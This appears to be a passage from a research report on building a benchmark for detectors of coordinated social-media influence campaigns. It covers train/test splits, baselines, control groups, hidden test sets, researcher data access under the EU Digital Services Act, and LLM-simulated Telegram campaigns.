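Leaving out one country still lets a detector train on campaigns that came after the one it is tested on. The 26 campaigns allow a stricter test that needs only one training set. Five campaigns (Russia_1, Russia_2, Iran_1, Bangladesh and the larger Venezuelan one) have no posts after 2018. A detector could train on these and be tested only on posts from 2019 and 2020. Ten of the 14 groups would then appear only in the test data, and seven of those have more than 50 campaign accounts. The remaining Russian, Iranian and Venezuelan campaigns would test transfer to later activity by a known country.

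After filtering, Russia_1 has 70% of the training accounts in this design, so it needs a cap like the one Echeverría and colleagues used. Some accounts may have posted little after 2018, so the benchmark's designers would have to recount each group before deciding which ones to score.

### Hard controls and trivial baselines

In 24 of the 26 campaigns, campaign accounts have more recorded posts on average than their controls. A classifier that learned to flag long histories would therefore pass most cross-campaign tests, even when the test actor was left out of training. The main version of the benchmark should cut campaign histories to the length of the controls', and a second version should keep the full histories, to give a low and a high estimate of performance.

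Every results table should include three trivial baselines: a classifier that uses only how active an account was, one that uses only whether the account used hashtags, and one that flags every account. If a detector cannot beat the best of these on nine of ten actors, its results are not evidence that it recognises influence operations.

The benchmark also needs controls that are harder to tell apart from campaign accounts. Users of a campaign's hashtags are a reasonable main group, and random users are worth keeping as an easy check. The difficult cases are fans, activists and commercial spammers, and a single false alarm rate doesn't show how often a detector wrongly flags each of these groups. Collecting them from old Twitter data is now too expensive, but the 303,000 controls probably already include them, without labels.

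People could label the control accounts that matter most. For each of the 14 tests, several simple detectors would rank the controls, and two readers would label the 50 most suspicious. Each reader would go through 700 accounts with about 43 posts each, or about 30,000 posts. Fans and activists would count as false alarms, with a separate rate for each group. Spammers should be counted separately, since a detector that flags them has found another kind of coordinated deception.

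Six of the 14 control groups are also too small to show that a detector's false alarm rate is below 0.1%. A detector that flags none of 3,000 controls probably has a true rate below that, but each of these groups has fewer than 3,000. Adding controls from other campaigns would make the groups larger, but those people discussed something else and are easier to tell apart from the campaign's accounts.

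### What a result should contain

Each detector needs a cut-off chosen without the target's labels, for example one that flags 1% of the controls in the training campaigns. For every actor, the benchmark should publish recall, the false alarm rate for each control group, and the share of accounts the detector could score. Accounts without a score should count as unflagged. This matters most in campaigns such as Iran_5, where the filter kept 23 of 104 campaign accounts, so recall could not exceed 22%.

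Suppose a detector finds 134 of the 179 Spanish accounts that pass the filter and wrongly flags 11 controls. The unfiltered data have 216 campaign accounts and 1,681 controls, so recall is 62% and the false alarm rate is 0.65%. Precision is 92% in the test data, but it would be 49% if one account in 100 belonged to the campaign and 9% if one in 1,000 did. The results should include all three precision figures, because the first describes the dataset and the other two are closer to what a moderator would face.

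A single league table would reward detectors that do well on the most common kind of campaign. Average ranks, which Iannucci and colleagues used, are a reasonable summary if reported alongside the results for each actor.

### Privacy and hidden campaigns

Privacy rules limit what a public benchmark can contain. Seckin and colleagues replaced the names and links in their data with codes, so an outsider cannot check whether Twitter later suspended a control account. Nor can an outsider group links by website to remove the sites that only one campaign used. The text of the posts remains and can reveal a person's politics or religion. Seckin and colleagues warn that combining it with other data could identify people.

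A public benchmark also loses value as people use it. Researchers will tune their methods to the 26 campaigns, and a language model may have been trained on the posts. The remedy is to keep a set of campaigns hidden. Entrants would submit a finished detector, and a custodian would run it on the hidden data and return only the scores. This also helps with privacy, since the detector can use real links and names that no entrant sees.

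Twitter's remaining published operations cannot serve as the hidden set because their labels are already public. Of the 43 operations Pote and colleagues analysed, 17 lack matched controls, including some from Serbia, Turkey and Saudi Arabia. These 17 can test only recall.

Publishing results for every campaign could also reveal hidden labels. In a hidden campaign of 25 accounts, each account changes recall by four percentage points. An entrant could submit the same detector twice, reversing its answer for one account, and work out that account's label from the change in the score. The custodian should therefore limit entries, round the scores, and publish the full results for each campaign only when a round ends and its labels become public. Each round would use up labelled campaigns, which are scarce.

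Choosing the custodian is harder than writing these rules. A platform has the best labels, but it would be judging methods that could expose failures in its own moderation, and it could end the arrangement as Twitter ended its public releases. A regulator has legal powers but would need staff who can run other people's software. A university or public research institute seems the best choice, provided several platforms supply the data. It could publish a digital fingerprint of the label file before each round, so anyone could later check that the labels had not changed.

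Echeverría and colleagues point out that once a defence is public, the people it targets can change their methods, and this applies to a benchmark too. Secrecy offers limited protection, because research papers already describe the main signals and a campaign operator who wants reach still has to amplify something. A sensible compromise is to publish the code, scores and rules but withhold the current round's posts and each detector's exact cut-off.

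### Where new data could come from

The 26 campaigns come from one platform, and their last posts date from 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Newer public data are hard to get from X and other platforms. Meta closed CrowdTangle, its widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

In Europe, the main alternative is Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which obliges platforms with more than about 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers data. Article 40(12) covers public data, which researchers request from the platform. Article 40(4) covers data that outsiders cannot normally see, and a national regulator decides who gets access. In principle, this non-public data could include the evidence missing from Twitter's labels, such as which accounts shared an operator.

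By mid-September 2026, regulators had approved no applications under Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which reports a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Regulators began assessing the first applications on 29 October 2025, as the Belgian media regulator Medienrat (2025) announced. They had received 49 by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most of these were for data from social media platforms.

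The process is slow partly because applicants must meet many conditions. They must belong to a research institution, study a "systemic risk" such as harm to elections, and publish their results free of charge (European Commission, 2025). They must also show that public data would not be enough. Bruns adds that they need strict data security and a separate application for each platform, and that regulators question them over several rounds. Applicants can be based outside the EU. Ireland's regulator decides most cases because most of the large platforms have their European base there. In 2026 the law firm Matheson was still waiting for that regulator's first "reasoned request", the formal demand that makes a platform hand over non-public data.

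Article 40(4) suits a hidden test better than a public archive. A vetted team could run detectors on protected data and publish the scores, which would meet the duty to publish results. But a regulator can withdraw access at any time, and running other people's detectors may not count as research into a systemic risk, although finding covert campaigns around elections plausibly would. The team would also have to know what data to request, and Bruns describes the data catalogues that platforms must publish as superficial so far.

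Access to public data is further along, although platforms disagree about what counts as public and some are slow to answer. The Commission has enforced this duty, and its first decision against a platform under the Act included a fine for X. The law now also covers Reddit, which the Commission added to its list of very large platforms in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Reddit has published labelled accounts before, so it is an obvious second platform to ask for labels and accompanying controls.

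### What simulated campaigns can test

Simulation does not need a platform's labels, because the researchers create the campaign and know every member. *TeleTwin* does this for Telegram, which publishes no data on accounts it has removed. It starts with 1.07 million real messages from 195 public channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran between March and August 2025. The researchers added invented campaigns to these messages and also built a simulated Telegram in which a language model ran 100 of the channels.

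Adding generated campaigns to real messages is more useful for a benchmark. The researchers could change one tactic at a time, such as rewording posts, spreading them over six hours, dropping links or posting less often, and see which detector failed. They tested 20 combinations and generated each campaign three times. Changing one tactic at a time isn't possible with archived campaigns, because two real operations differ in dozens of ways.

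The simulated Telegram is a less reliable test. The researchers built it from the data for March to May and compared it with what the same 100 channels really posted from June to August, a period that included the war between Iran and Israel. They also compared it with a simple statistical model that reuses each channel's old posts and becomes more active when official sources do:

| | Real channels | Language model | Statistical model |
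|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with real daily posts about the conflict | 1 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Rise in those posts on the first day of the war | 10.6 times | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Share of posts about the conflict | 27% | 52% | 22% |
| Forwarded messages that at least four channels passed on | 1.1% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| AUC of a classifier separating the posts from real ones | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.65 |

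The language model's posts followed the course of the war although the model was given no information about it, but its channels focused too much on the conflict and forwarded the same messages too often. Detectors failed in the simulation because the channels were so alike, so a benchmark that used this background would have rejected methods that worked well among real channels.

When the researchers let simulated genuine channels see the campaign's posts, some repeated its stories in their own words. These channels accounted for 11 of the about 65 false alarms that the detector that compares meaning raised in each run of one campaign. A detector based on similar content may therefore flag people a campaign has persuaded. Real data could not have shown this problem as clearly, because a platform's labels would not reveal which false alarms were of this kind.

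Adding campaigns written by a language model to real data creates another shortcut. If a classifier can separate the model's posts from human ones with an AUC of 0.96, a supervised detector trained on these campaigns could learn to recognise machine writing instead of coordination. It would then score much worse on campaigns run by human operators, and it would wrongly flag ordinary users who write with AI. The benchmark could reduce this risk by having the same language model rewrite some of the genuine channels' posts.

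Simulations cannot show how often real operators use these tactics. Real operators may spend months building an account's credibility, and the simulated operators in *TeleTwin* did not react to detection. A method can also do well on simulated accounts and poorly on real ones, as Iannucci and colleagues' method did. The benchmark should therefore include simulated campaigns only as a separate stress test and exclude their scores from the average for real operations.

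*TeleTwin* has a workable release policy. It publishes the campaign labels, detector code and settings, but withholds the campaign posts and the prompts that produced them. Other researchers can request the generator.
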